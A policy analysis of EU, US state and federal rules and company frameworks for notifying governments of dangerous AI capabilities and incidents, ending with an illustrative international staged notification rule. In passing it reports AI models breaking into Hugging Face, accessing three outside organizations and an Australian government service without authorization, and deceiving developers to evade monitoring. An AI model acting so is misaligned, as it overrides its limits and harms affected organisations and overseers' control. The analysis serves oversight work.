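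A model meets the condition if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the European Commission explains as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That would make the trigger relative to the rest of the field. In practice, compute stands in for capability, because the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in total. A developer can work out that number before training begins, which makes early notice possible.

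A developer whose model is presumed to pose systemic risk can argue that it exceptionally does not, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate a model that the presumption doesn't cover, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Evidence of a surprising capability can therefore bring a model under the rules, but someone other than the developer may have to notice the capability.

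Training compute is a poor guide to what a model can do, which is what the Commission most needs to know. Every new flagship model from a leading developer passes 10²⁵ FLOP, so the developer sends the same notice for a modest update as for a major advance. The developer has to show only that the model meets the condition and doesn't have to describe the model's capabilities.

A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the EU's detailed rules said they had assumed the rules would apply to 5 to 15 companies. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. Better algorithms cause the opposite problem, because they let equally capable models stay below the threshold. If algorithms improve 3x a year, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations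 to train would take only 10²⁵ about 25 months later, and would fall below the threshold soon afterwards.

It's also unclear how far the Act covers unreleased models. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. A legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), argues that the duties to document, test and secure a model, and to report incidents, all depend on a market release. On that reading, those duties might not apply to the models that broke into Hugging Face during an OpenAI test.

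The European Commission reads the law more broadly, at least for the first notice. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* tells developers to notify "when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models", which fits the law's wording about learning that a model will meet the condition. A model on its way to release therefore seems to be covered. It is less clear whether the law covers a model that the company intends to keep for its own research, the kind that could speed up AI development most.

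### Trigger points and updates in the EU Code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives the details. Signing is voluntary, and most of the relevant developers have signed, but the legal duties behind the Code apply whether or not a company signs. Following the Code helps a company show that it complies with the Act, though it isn't conclusive proof.

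Signatories must describe and justify "trigger points" at which they will run lighter tests, such as automated ones. They can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, computation per answer or the tools available to the model. A 4x multiple of effective compute or a three-month interval would qualify, but the Code doesn't set a number. The test results may lead to a full assessment, but they don't automatically go to anyone outside the company.

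Signatories also have to define risk tiers and estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and signatories have to explain their assumptions. The estimate is part of their framework, which they must send unredacted to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within five business days of approving it.

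In principle, a regulator gets a forecast of the next dangerous level before any model reaches it. This is the most promising early warning in the current rules, though its value depends on how often companies revise it. Signatories must keep the framework up to date, but regular reviews can be 12 months apart unless there are grounds for an earlier one. OpenAI's first model rated Critical in cybersecurity came about seven months after its first rated High.

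Reaching a new tier doesn't itself require a developer to notify the AI Office. The Office normally learns of it from the Model Report, which describes the model's risks and safeguards and is due by the time the model goes on the market. A developer acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version without delay. The report must also cover developments that change the wider risk, such as a new architecture that makes training much more efficient or a model whose written reasoning is harder for people to follow.

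A capability jump after release can trigger a report. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code, a signatory must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". Examples include a near miss and a material change in capability through more post-training, new tools or more computation per answer.

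If a company deliberately changes a model, it must finish the update before it releases the change. In other cases it has "a reasonable amount of time" to complete the update, and must then give the AI Office access within five business days of a "confirmed" update. An update counts as confirmed once it has the approvals that the company's own procedures require, so the company decides when the five days begin.

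A calendar rule limits the delay for a signatory's most capable models on the market, which need an updated report at least every six months. The company can skip it in three situations:

- The model's capabilities, tendencies and uses haven't changed since the last report.
- The company will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe as, or safer than, an accepted reference model.

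The second exemption could matter for a company that releases models frequently, because it would often be less than a month from releasing a stronger model when an update fell due. The new model would still need its own report.

### Incident deadlines

Signatories must report serious incidents by fixed deadlines. Each deadline runs from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm counts as awareness.

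| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

A company has longer to report a death than a cyberattack, presumably because an attack can still be spreading while the company investigates. After the initial report, the company sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

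These deadlines are the clearest in any of the rules, because an outsider can often establish when a breach happened. They are not useful as an early warning of capability. A near miss doesn't require its own incident report, but the report on a related incident should include data on near misses.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but mainly changed other parts of the law. The amending regulation took effect on July 27 and includes fixed delays for the rules on high-risk AI systems, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written while lawmakers were negotiating the regulation, noted that the delay would not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

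Those powers took effect on August 2, as planned. The Commission can demand information, get access to a model to test it, require safeguards and order a company to withdraw a model. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission prefers to start with technical discussions and use these powers if the discussions aren't sufficient.

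The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. According to Huxiu, the requests went to more than 30 companies and concerned systemic risk.

In October, Euronews reported that the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned two incidents from the summer: the attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorized access to three outside organizations. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews story.

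Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission sounded more certain in September, when its spokesman said it could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The dispute also matters for capability triggers. In both cases, the public already knew that something had gone wrong. If the Commission's authority over unreleased models is uncertain even after a break-in, it will be even harder for the Commission to demand information about an unreleased model that has merely done unexpectedly well on a test.

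### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure, and places most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Later training counts towards the total, as Huxiu notes, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages.

A large developer has to publish a report, including summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Like the EU's Model Report, this report may be informative about capability, but it comes when users are about to get the model.

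SB 53 also reaches models that a company uses only internally. Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It can choose another reasonable schedule if it informs the office. A sudden jump in capability doesn't make the next summary due sooner. But the summaries give a government regular information about unreleased models, which the EU rules may not.

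Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most incidents on the law's list involve harm that has already happened, such as a loss of control that causes injury or death.

A developer must also report a model that uses deception to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This trigger depends on the model's behavior, so it can apply before anyone is hurt. But if a model breaks into another company without deceiving its developer or injuring anyone, that might not count as a critical safety incident. If the EU Code covers the model, the developer must report a serious breach of that kind within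 five days.

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish under it, and California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a company includes a voluntary trigger in its SB 53 framework, the state can therefore enforce it.

New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, a shorter deadline than SB 53's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. Under the timetable agreed at signing, it won't take effect until January 1, 2027. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

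Huxiu also cites an Illinois act that names development itself as a trigger for regulation. But Huxiu notes that the main disclosure duties in the state laws still apply at deployment, and that the states supervise earlier stages indirectly, through assessments of internal use and annual outside audits.

### The US federal government

An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the federal government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly created no licensing requirement. However, on June 12 the Commerce Department used its authority over exports to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic could not restore them until July 1.

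OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 after a request from the government. Another Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), concludes from these events that the United States now licenses models in practice.

The only publicly known trigger is a planned release. In early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials would not disclose how the framework works. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a model has to reach some level of capability before the government wants to see it, or whether a large improvement over the previous model would count.

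Even with the full 30 days, the government might see a model long after the developer's staff began using it. The phrase "up to" also sets no minimum. The episode in June gives developers a strong reason to cooperate anyway, but a company can't prepare for a threshold it doesn't know, and nobody outside the government can judge whether officials apply the threshold consistently.

### How the legal wording entered the frameworks

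The company frameworks helped shape the laws, and phrases from the laws have since appeared in the frameworks.

The clearest case is Google's rule for retesting an updated model. Under the EU Code, a company must update its Model Report when something has materially undermined "the justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable". Google's second condition for a new full assessment refers to the same justification in the same words, omitting only "systemic".

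The final Code appeared five months after Google dropped its 6x safety buffer, so it can't be the reason for that change, but it is probably the reason for the current rule's wording. As a result, a single judgment now affects both testing and reporting. If Google decides a change isn't material, it doesn't have to run a new assessment, and it will probably see no reason to send the AI Office an update between the regular ones.

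OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers risks of "greater than 50 fatalities or $1 billion" in property damage from one incident, the same thresholds as in California's SB 53. The law also counts serious injuries, which OpenAI's summary of the definition omits. Both thresholds are far below the standard for severe harm in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

The capability tiers moved in the other direction, from OpenAI's own rules into its legal document. Tier 2 and Tier 3 for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical weapons closely follow the High and Critical thresholds of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI also describes its practice of treating a model as above a threshold when it can't rule out that the model has crossed it. Such a precautionary finding can therefore determine a model's legal risk tier, but it still doesn't require OpenAI to notify a government immediately.

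OpenAI's public text is less strict than the Code in several places. The Code requires signatories to provide an updated report every six months unless an exemption applies, while OpenAI will "determine whether to update" its report every six months. The Code exempts models whose capabilities "have not changed", and OpenAI exempts those whose capabilities "have not materially changed". The Code also requires signatories to run light tests at defined trigger points, but OpenAI "may from time to time" run them, for instance when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe the risk has changed.

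The document is only a public summary for EU purposes, so the version the AI Office receives may be stricter. The public summary includes no numerical trigger for testing and no forecast of when OpenAI expects to reach the next tier.

Anthropic addresses the specific thresholds set by laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents, not in its main policy. This keeps the policy readable and lets the company go further than the law. It also means that promises such as the 30-day analysis aren't automatically part of the framework that California can enforce.

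### From training to release

A government might hear little about a new model, even from a developer subject to all these rules. Suppose such a developer trains a new flagship model and releases it 220 days later.

| Day | What happens | What the developer has to send |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It knows that the run will exceed 10²⁵ operations | Notice to the European Commission by day 14 |
| 120 | The model passes an alert threshold | Nothing |
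| 130 | Staff start using the model for research | A summary for California, if there is an assessment, at the next quarterly date |
| 150 | The developer can no longer rule out a dangerous capability | Nothing immediate |
| 220 | Release | Model Report to the AI Office and a public report under SB 53 |

The Commission knows from day 14 that a large model is in development. It might learn nothing about that model's abilities for almost seven months, unless the developer revises its forecast of the next risk tier or the AI Office asks. California's summary could arrive at any time in the three months after day 130, which may be after the model's release.

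Companies can disclose more than these rules require. OpenAI's announcement in August that it couldn't rule out Critical capability in GPT-6 Astra appears to have exceeded what they required at the time. Anthropic's 30-day promise would also cover the finding on day 150, if the dangerous capability concerned automated research or misalignment and the company judged the risk significantly higher than that of earlier models.

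The last column of the comparison shows whether a rise in capability is enough to trigger each duty before any harm occurs.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Binding? | Does a capability jump suffice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google framework | Critical level reached, with unmitigated and material public risk | None | Government authorities | No, an aim | Only at the critical level, without adequate safeguards |
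| Anthropic policy, release | Model "significantly more capable" than those analyzed | At release | Public | No | Yes, once released |
| Anthropic policy, internal use | Misalignment or research risks significantly exceed those analyzed | 30 days after the finding | Public | No | Yes, if it raises those risks enough |
| EU AI Act | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | 2 weeks | European Commission | Yes | In principle; in practice compute |
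| EU Code, framework | New or updated framework, with forecast of next risk tier | 5 business days after approval | AI Office | For signatories, as a way to comply | Only if it changes the framework |
| EU Code, Model Report | Market release | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | AI Office | Same | No |
| EU Code, report update | Case for accepting the risks materially undermined | Reasonable time, then 5 business days after approval; regular updates every 6 months | AI Office | Same | Yes, for models already on the market |
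| EU Code, incidents | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Same | No |
| California SB 53, release | New or substantially modified frontier model | By release | Public | Yes | No |
| California SB 53, internal use | Calendar | Every 3 months, or another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services | Yes | No, but it covers unreleased models |
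| California SB 53, incidents | Critical safety incident, including some deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority in urgent cases | Yes | No, but some deception counts before harm |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours | State of New York | From January 1, 2027 | No |
| US federal framework | Planned release; other triggers unpublished | Access up to 30 days before release | US government | Formally voluntary | Unknown |

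## Drafting an international notification rule

No known rule requires one government to tell another that a developer on its territory has built a dangerously capable model. The closest is a channel for AI incidents, which the United States and China agreed to set up after a summit in September 2026. They also scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). The two governments don't yet use the same term. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the White House on "SI incidents" (for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term) and the Chinese State Council on "AI incidents".

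As of November 17, public statements didn't specify what counts as a reportable incident, who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). States still have to define what triggers a notification, as they have done for disease and radiation.

### Two treaties that already require notice

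The International Health Regulations require countries to report dangerous outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO). The first version, in 1969, covered six diseases, and later amendments cut the list to three. PAHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) explains that the 2005 revision extended the rules to any potential international emergency, partly because new diseases that weren't on the list kept emerging.

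The current trigger is in Annex 2 and has two parts. A short list of diseases, including smallpox and SARS, always requires notice, even for one case. For most other events, officials answer four questions:

- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

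Two yes answers are enough to require notice. The first question, whether the outbreak is serious, is about a level, like an absolute trigger. The second, whether it is unexpected, depends on what is normal for the place and season, like a relative trigger. An outbreak that is both serious and unexpected therefore requires notice even if it seems unlikely to spread.

The amended International Health Regulations, as published by the Council of the EU, require a country to notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing the event. Countries should also be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, which discourages them from prolonging the assessment to delay notice. Under the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*, the 24 hours for a disease on the always-notify list begin when the UK confirms a case. If officials strongly suspect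 a case but can't confirm it, they may discuss it with WHO before the 24 hours begin.

WHO, rather than the notifying country, decides whether there is an international emergency, with advice from outside experts, and then recommends health measures. This makes it easier for countries to report early, because they can notify WHO without conceding that there is an emergency.

The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), adopted five months after the Chernobyl disaster, has a simpler trigger. A state must give notice if an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release has crossed or may cross a border in a way that could matter for another state's safety.

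The state must notify the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the countries that may be affected "forthwith", and it can notify those countries directly or through the IAEA. The convention doesn't define "forthwith" in hours. The state must then provide details "promptly", including the cause, the expected course of the release and any protective measures, and can provide them in confidence. It must also answer questions from affected states as far as is reasonably practicable, and keep a contact point available around the clock.

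The convention sets no penalty for failing to report an accident, and a state can opt out of binding dispute settlement when it joins. It covers any nuclear reactor "wherever located", but its list of covered activities leaves out nuclear weapons. States may voluntarily report accidents outside that list. An AI agreement would probably have a similar gap for military models.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

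Outbreaks and radioactive clouds leave evidence in other countries. Swedish nuclear workers detected the fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union announced the accident, so hiding such an event is risky. But an unreleased model that suddenly improves at hacking leaves no trace abroad. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, call a general version of this problem "detection asymmetry", in which developers see almost all the early evidence and have the least institutional incentive to report it.

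Capability is also harder to measure. Laboratories in different countries can confirm smallpox with the same kind of test, but a model's score depends on how testers elicit its capabilities. Writing about arms control in Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, former US national security adviser Jake Sullivan argues that missiles and warheads can be counted, but that it is harder to discern everything an algorithm can do. He adds that the line between peaceful and dangerous uses is much less clear for AI than for nuclear technology, because one model can serve both.

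No country wants an outbreak, but a more capable model is an asset. A rival that reads a notice about such a model may learn how far behind it is.

The biggest difference may be in what the recipient can do. A country that learns of a radioactive cloud can keep people indoors and check food. After a warning about cyber capability, it can patch important systems and watch its networks more closely. After a warning about biological capability, it might tighten screening of DNA orders. But a country that learns a rival's AI research has doubled in speed has no obvious way to protect itself, and may try to speed up its own research. The case for notifying other states is therefore strongest in cybersecurity and weakest in AI research, even though faster research may be the greater danger in the long run.

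### Published proposals

Most published proposals concern incidents rather than rises in capability. Gomez and colleagues offer the most detailed trigger, which uses eight criteria to sort incidents into three outcomes: international escalation, an alert to share information, or no international response. An incident escalates immediately, whether or not anyone has been harmed, if a model gives help with CBRN weapons, someone steals model weights, or the developer loses control.

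The paper gives three conditions that together justify acting before harm occurs: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the cause and the resulting harm. This part is modeled on the always-notify list in the health regulations.

Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten cases. Five led to escalation, two led to an alert, and three were discarded. One discarded case was an alleged ricin plot in India in which nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. None of the ten was a jump in test results. They treat tests before deployment as a separate matter and apply the trigger to what developers see in real use. On that reading, OpenAI's August finding about Astra wouldn't have qualified, but the break-in at Hugging Face probably would have, as a loss of control.

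In a companion piece, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado stress that a trigger works only if it is clear who has the necessary data at each point. This matters even more for capability triggers than for incident triggers.

Other proposals differ on who should hear and whether notice should be compulsory.

- *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a bilateral, voluntary channel limited to technical information about incidents. Officials would use it routinely so that it works in an emergency.
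- *Incident reporting* proposes reports between the United States and China within 48 hours of an incident. They would include a model card, the nature of the failure, whether it has been contained, its effects and the follow-up measures. Given the mistrust between the countries, the authors expect reporting to be most feasible if it is voluntary, confidential and non-punitive.
- *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) would have developers notify their own government within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and the government would coordinate containment. It cites the rule that American laboratories report within 24 hours if an organism escapes containment.
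- IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a series of dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists, comes closest to a capability trigger. It wants countries to register models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds, under globally aligned requirements. Countries without such rules would risk losing access to global markets.
- *AI red lines* proposes a public website to track how close models are to dangerous thresholds, using the developers' own evaluations.

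*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) instead proposes limits on training compute and monitoring of chips. States can verify compute much more easily than capability. But restricting what developers may train would require far more of states than a duty to inform would.

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) opposes an arms-control-style deal and recommends that the two countries exchange technical best practices without negotiating commitments. It also recommends that delegations include both senior officials and technical experts, because talks in Geneva in 2024 stalled when the two sides' delegations didn't match.

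In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren favor a more durable arrangement than occasional talks, modeled on the maritime safety consultation agreement between the American and Chinese militaries. They conclude from such precedents that dialogue lasts when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit.

These positions conflict less than they appear to, because they mostly address different steps. A state can require its own developers to report to it while exchanging information with other states voluntarily. The main dispute is whether a capability finding should ever be shared across borders when there has been no accident and no one has been harmed. The US-China proposals mostly avoid this question by covering only incidents, and the channel agreed in September appears to do the same.

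### Choices for the drafter

Drafters first have to decide what to measure. A government with access to records can check training compute, but compute is a poor guide to capability. Test results measure dangerous capabilities more directly, though they depend on how well testers elicit those capabilities. Incidents are the easiest to date and verify, but they come too late for a warning. It makes sense to use compute to trigger testing, since a false alarm at that stage does little harm, and to use test results to trigger notification.

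The last fully assessed model is the best baseline for deciding when to retest, as under Anthropic's 2024 rule, but a fixed level is better for notices between states. A threshold of "four times the last model" means something different at each company, and a weak developer catching up would trigger as many notices as a leading one.

The health regulations suggest a way to combine the two. A result could count as "unexpected" if it exceeded the developer's forecast. Each developer would file a range for its next result in every dangerous domain, set so that the model had a 10% chance of scoring above it. The developer would have to give notice only if the model scored above the range and was also within some distance of the dangerous level, so a weak model that doubled its score would not require notice.

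If ten developers each assessed three domains twice a year, well-calibrated forecasts would produce about six surprises a year (10 × 3 × 2 × 0.1). A developer might file very wide ranges to avoid surprises, but this would be visible in its record, because far fewer than 10% of its results would be above those ranges.

Someone then has to judge the result. The developer knows the model best and can act fastest, but it benefits from a reassuring answer. A government institute or an outside evaluator such as METR is more independent but needs access and time. An international body would be the most neutral, but it would need staff who can test frontier models and whom rival states trust with them. The health regulations separate the early notice from the authoritative judgment. AI rules could do the same by counting the notification deadline from the developer's own finding and having a government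 institute check that finding afterwards.

Who should be notified depends partly on who might be harmed. The nuclear convention requires notice first to the states that may be affected. A channel between the United States and China can't provide that notice to other countries. EconoTimes reports that in June 2026, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. Australia had the best claim to a warning in that case, although OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual records.

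It can still be right to start with a small group. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* argues that the two countries lead in frontier AI and that coordination is easier with fewer parties. Publication reaches everyone. That is sometimes best for cyber capability, because most of the people who must patch systems work outside government, but it is a poor choice for the details of a biological finding.

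For capability findings, a drafter gains more by limiting how long the assessment can take than by cutting the notice period from 48 hours to 24. At a growth rate of 9x a year, effective compute rises by about 1% in 48 hours, compared with 20% in a month of testing. Hours do matter when weights have been stolen or a model is loose on a network.

It also matters when the notification period starts. *Incident reporting* starts it at the incident, which may be over before anyone notices, while *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* starts it at discovery. Starting at discovery is fairer, but it rewards a developer for not looking for incidents. A deadline for the assessment limits this problem.

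Finally, the parties have to agree on what happens after a notice. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, warns that without shared criteria and an understanding of how to respond, a country could mistake a technical event for an attack. At a minimum, the sender should have to answer questions, as under the nuclear convention. An automatic halt to development would give more protection, but because each notice would stop work, developers and governments would look for reasons not to send one.

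### A staged rule, as an illustration

The following rule is an illustration, not a published proposal. It covers cyber and CBRN capabilities and assumes that developers measure effective compute every two weeks during training.

| Stage | What sets it off | What the developer does | Who hears, and by when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Test | Effective compute reaches 4x that of the last fully assessed model, or six months have passed | Completes a full assessment within 30 days | Nobody outside the company |
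| 2. Home notice | A result reaches an alert threshold for the first time | Retests at 2x instead of 4x | Home government, in confidence, within 72 hours |
| 3. Interstate notice | The developer can't rule out that a model has reached the dangerous level | Applies the safeguards for that level, then confirms or withdraws the finding within 30 days | Home government within 24 hours; other participating states within another 24 |

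The home notice would include the test, the score, the threshold and an estimate of when the dangerous level might arrive. The interstate notice would name the domain, the date and the safeguards in place, and state that the finding is unconfirmed.

#### How many tests and notices

If N developers' effective compute grows by a factor G each year, and each retests at every multiple K, then

retests per year = N × ln G / ln K

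For ten developers, that gives:

| Growth in effective compute | Retest at 2x | Retest at 4x | Retest at 6x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9x a year | 32 | 16 | 12 |
| 35x a year | 51 | 26 | 20 |
| 81x a year | 63 | 32 | 25 |

The six-month limit sets a minimum of 20 tests a year, so at 9x growth the illustrative rule would require about 20, not 16. That is two for each developer, or two months of work if each test takes a month. The formula assumes smooth growth and one leading model per developer. A company with several lines of models would need more tests.

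Few of those tests would lead to a notice. Google's published reports record five alerts for Gemini models between March 2025 and July 2026, but only two were the first in their domain. Ten developers with the same record would send about 38 notices a year if every alert required one, and 15 if only the first in each domain did. A government office can handle either number, but it would learn little from a fourth notice that the newest model is above the same cyber threshold.

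Notices between states would be even rarer. From May 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced at least four new "cannot rule out" findings, three for biological or related weapons (Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think) and one for cybersecurity (Astra). That is about one per company per year, so ten similar developers would produce about ten notices a year.

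Many notices won't prove correct. OpenAI confirmed its finding on Astra, but Google later concluded that Deep Think had been below the threshold. If every notice had to be right, almost none would be sent, so the parties should expect withdrawals and treat them as normal.

#### One model through all three stages

Suppose a developer begins a four-month training run on February 1, 2027. The run's effective compute grows at a constant rate and will reach 10x that of the last fully assessed model by the end.

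| Date (2027) | What happens | Who knows |
|---|---|---|
| February 1 | Training begins | Developer |
| March 29 | A routine measurement shows 4.7x, so stage 1 begins | Developer |
| April 26 | The assessment finds that the March model is above the cyber alert threshold | Developer |
| April 29 | Home notice is due; the next test will come at 2x the March model | Home government |
| May 24 | The run reaches 9.3x, twice the March figure, so a second assessment begins | Home government |
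| June 1 | Training ends | Home government |
| June 16 | The developer can't rule out the dangerous level | Developer |
| June 17 | The developer notifies its government | Home government |
| June 18 | Interstate notice is due | Participating states |
| July 16 | Deadline to confirm or withdraw the finding | Participating states |
| August 16 | Planned release | Public |

The home government gets notice 109 days before release, and other states get notice 59 days before. In the real case of Astra, OpenAI first announced the model publicly 27 days before release. Two months is enough time to patch many important systems, though not all.

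The example also shows that assessment results can arrive too late. When the first result arrives on April 26, the run has already reached 7x, so the result describes an out-of-date model. The step down to 2x helps, but the second assessment still ends 15 days after training does. If staff start using the finished model on June 1, nobody will yet know how dangerous it is. A stricter rule would limit internal use until the assessment ends.

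In a less favorable version, the developer can't rule out the dangerous level after the first assessment. Stages 2 and 3 then begin on the same day, so the home government gets no head start. This is roughly what happened with Deep Think and CBRN weapons. The staged rule still produces a notice, because it doesn't require a model to pass through the stages in order.

### Objections and replies

**Thresholds differ between companies, and companies can change them.** One developer may give notice of a model that another would consider harmless. Gomez and colleagues describe a similar problem with ongoing harms, where developers set their own baselines and no one examines the differences.

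States have made some progress. They agreed at the AI summit in Seoul to work towards a shared understanding of thresholds, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) finds that the EU, the United States and China are converging on capability-based assessment, tiered responses and rapid reporting. But these features are broad, and states are still a long way from agreeing on a test score.

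A rule can start without common thresholds if each developer files its own thresholds with its home government in advance. A developer that raises a threshold would have to give notice and repeat the old test on its next model. Government institutes could also run one shared set of tests on every frontier model, which would reveal whose thresholds are unusually high. The thresholds would still differ, so for the first few years states would be comparing notices that don't mean quite the same thing.

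**Notice could reveal secrets or speed up a race.** A recipient can defend against a model without knowing how the developer trained it, so the notice can leave that out. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting cooperation with limited, non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could hinder cooperation.

That doesn't fully answer the objection, because rivals who learn that a capability exists also learn that it is achievable. In cybersecurity, though, OpenAI published its finding on Astra, so a confidential notice would have given away less. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) also reports that experts see room to cooperate on shared vulnerabilities such as cybersecurity. For AI research, the objection seems right, at least for now. A finding that research has accelerated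 should go to the home government and an independent evaluator, and to other states only once they have agreed on what they would do with it.

**Developers may test less to avoid giving notice.** This is a serious risk under any rule in which only a bad result creates a duty. The illustrative rule reduces the risk by requiring tests regardless of what the developer suspects. A drafter can go further by treating a missed assessment as a "cannot rule out" finding, so that a developer that skips the test must still give notice.

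Weak elicitation is harder to prevent than missed tests. Keeping the first notice confidential and free of penalties reduces the incentive to elicit weakly, and a government institute can retest a sample of models. The sample needn't be large. If the institute retests one in five assessments, a developer that runs two a year and cheats on all of them has about a 59% chance of being retested at least once within two years (1 − 0.8⁴). To detect the cheating, the retest would still have to elicit what the developer's test missed.

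Some states won't join, but a notification treaty doesn't need many members to be useful. The nuclear convention came into force after only three states had agreed to it. Its members must notify any state that may be physically affected, including non-members. A member without nuclear activities that borders a non-member with a nuclear program can ask the IAEA to look into setting up a radiation monitoring system.

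AI has no equivalent of that monitoring system, so a non-member could develop a dangerous model unseen. However, only a few states matter, because few countries have developers at the frontier. IDAIS's condition on market access would give other states a reason to join, but the strength of that incentive would depend on how willing large markets were to enforce the condition. If either the United States or China stayed out, the treaty would miss much of the frontier, and members would have to rely on testing the models that country's developers released.

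No single party controls an open-weight model. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can fine-tune the model and nobody can recall it. A later user who makes the model dangerous may have no duty to report, or may be the person the rule is meant to guard against.

Only the developer controls a model until its weights are published, so a notice must come before publication to be useful. A drafter can require a full assessment before release, whatever the effective-compute multiple, and a larger safety buffer. Allowing for a 5x gain from outsiders' improvements instead of 2x raises the required buffer from 9.6x to 24x. For the assessment, the developer would also have to fine-tune the model for dangerous tasks, as a capable attacker would.

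After a developer publishes a model's weights, governments have to take over the duty to keep testing it. Every state, including those that trust each other least, can test open weights and compare results without the developer's help. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) suggests that international bodies such as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons could develop common evaluations and share information on AI-related CBRN risks. If one of these bodies finds that a new technique has made an old open model dangerous, it can warn every state at once, though no one can withdraw the model.
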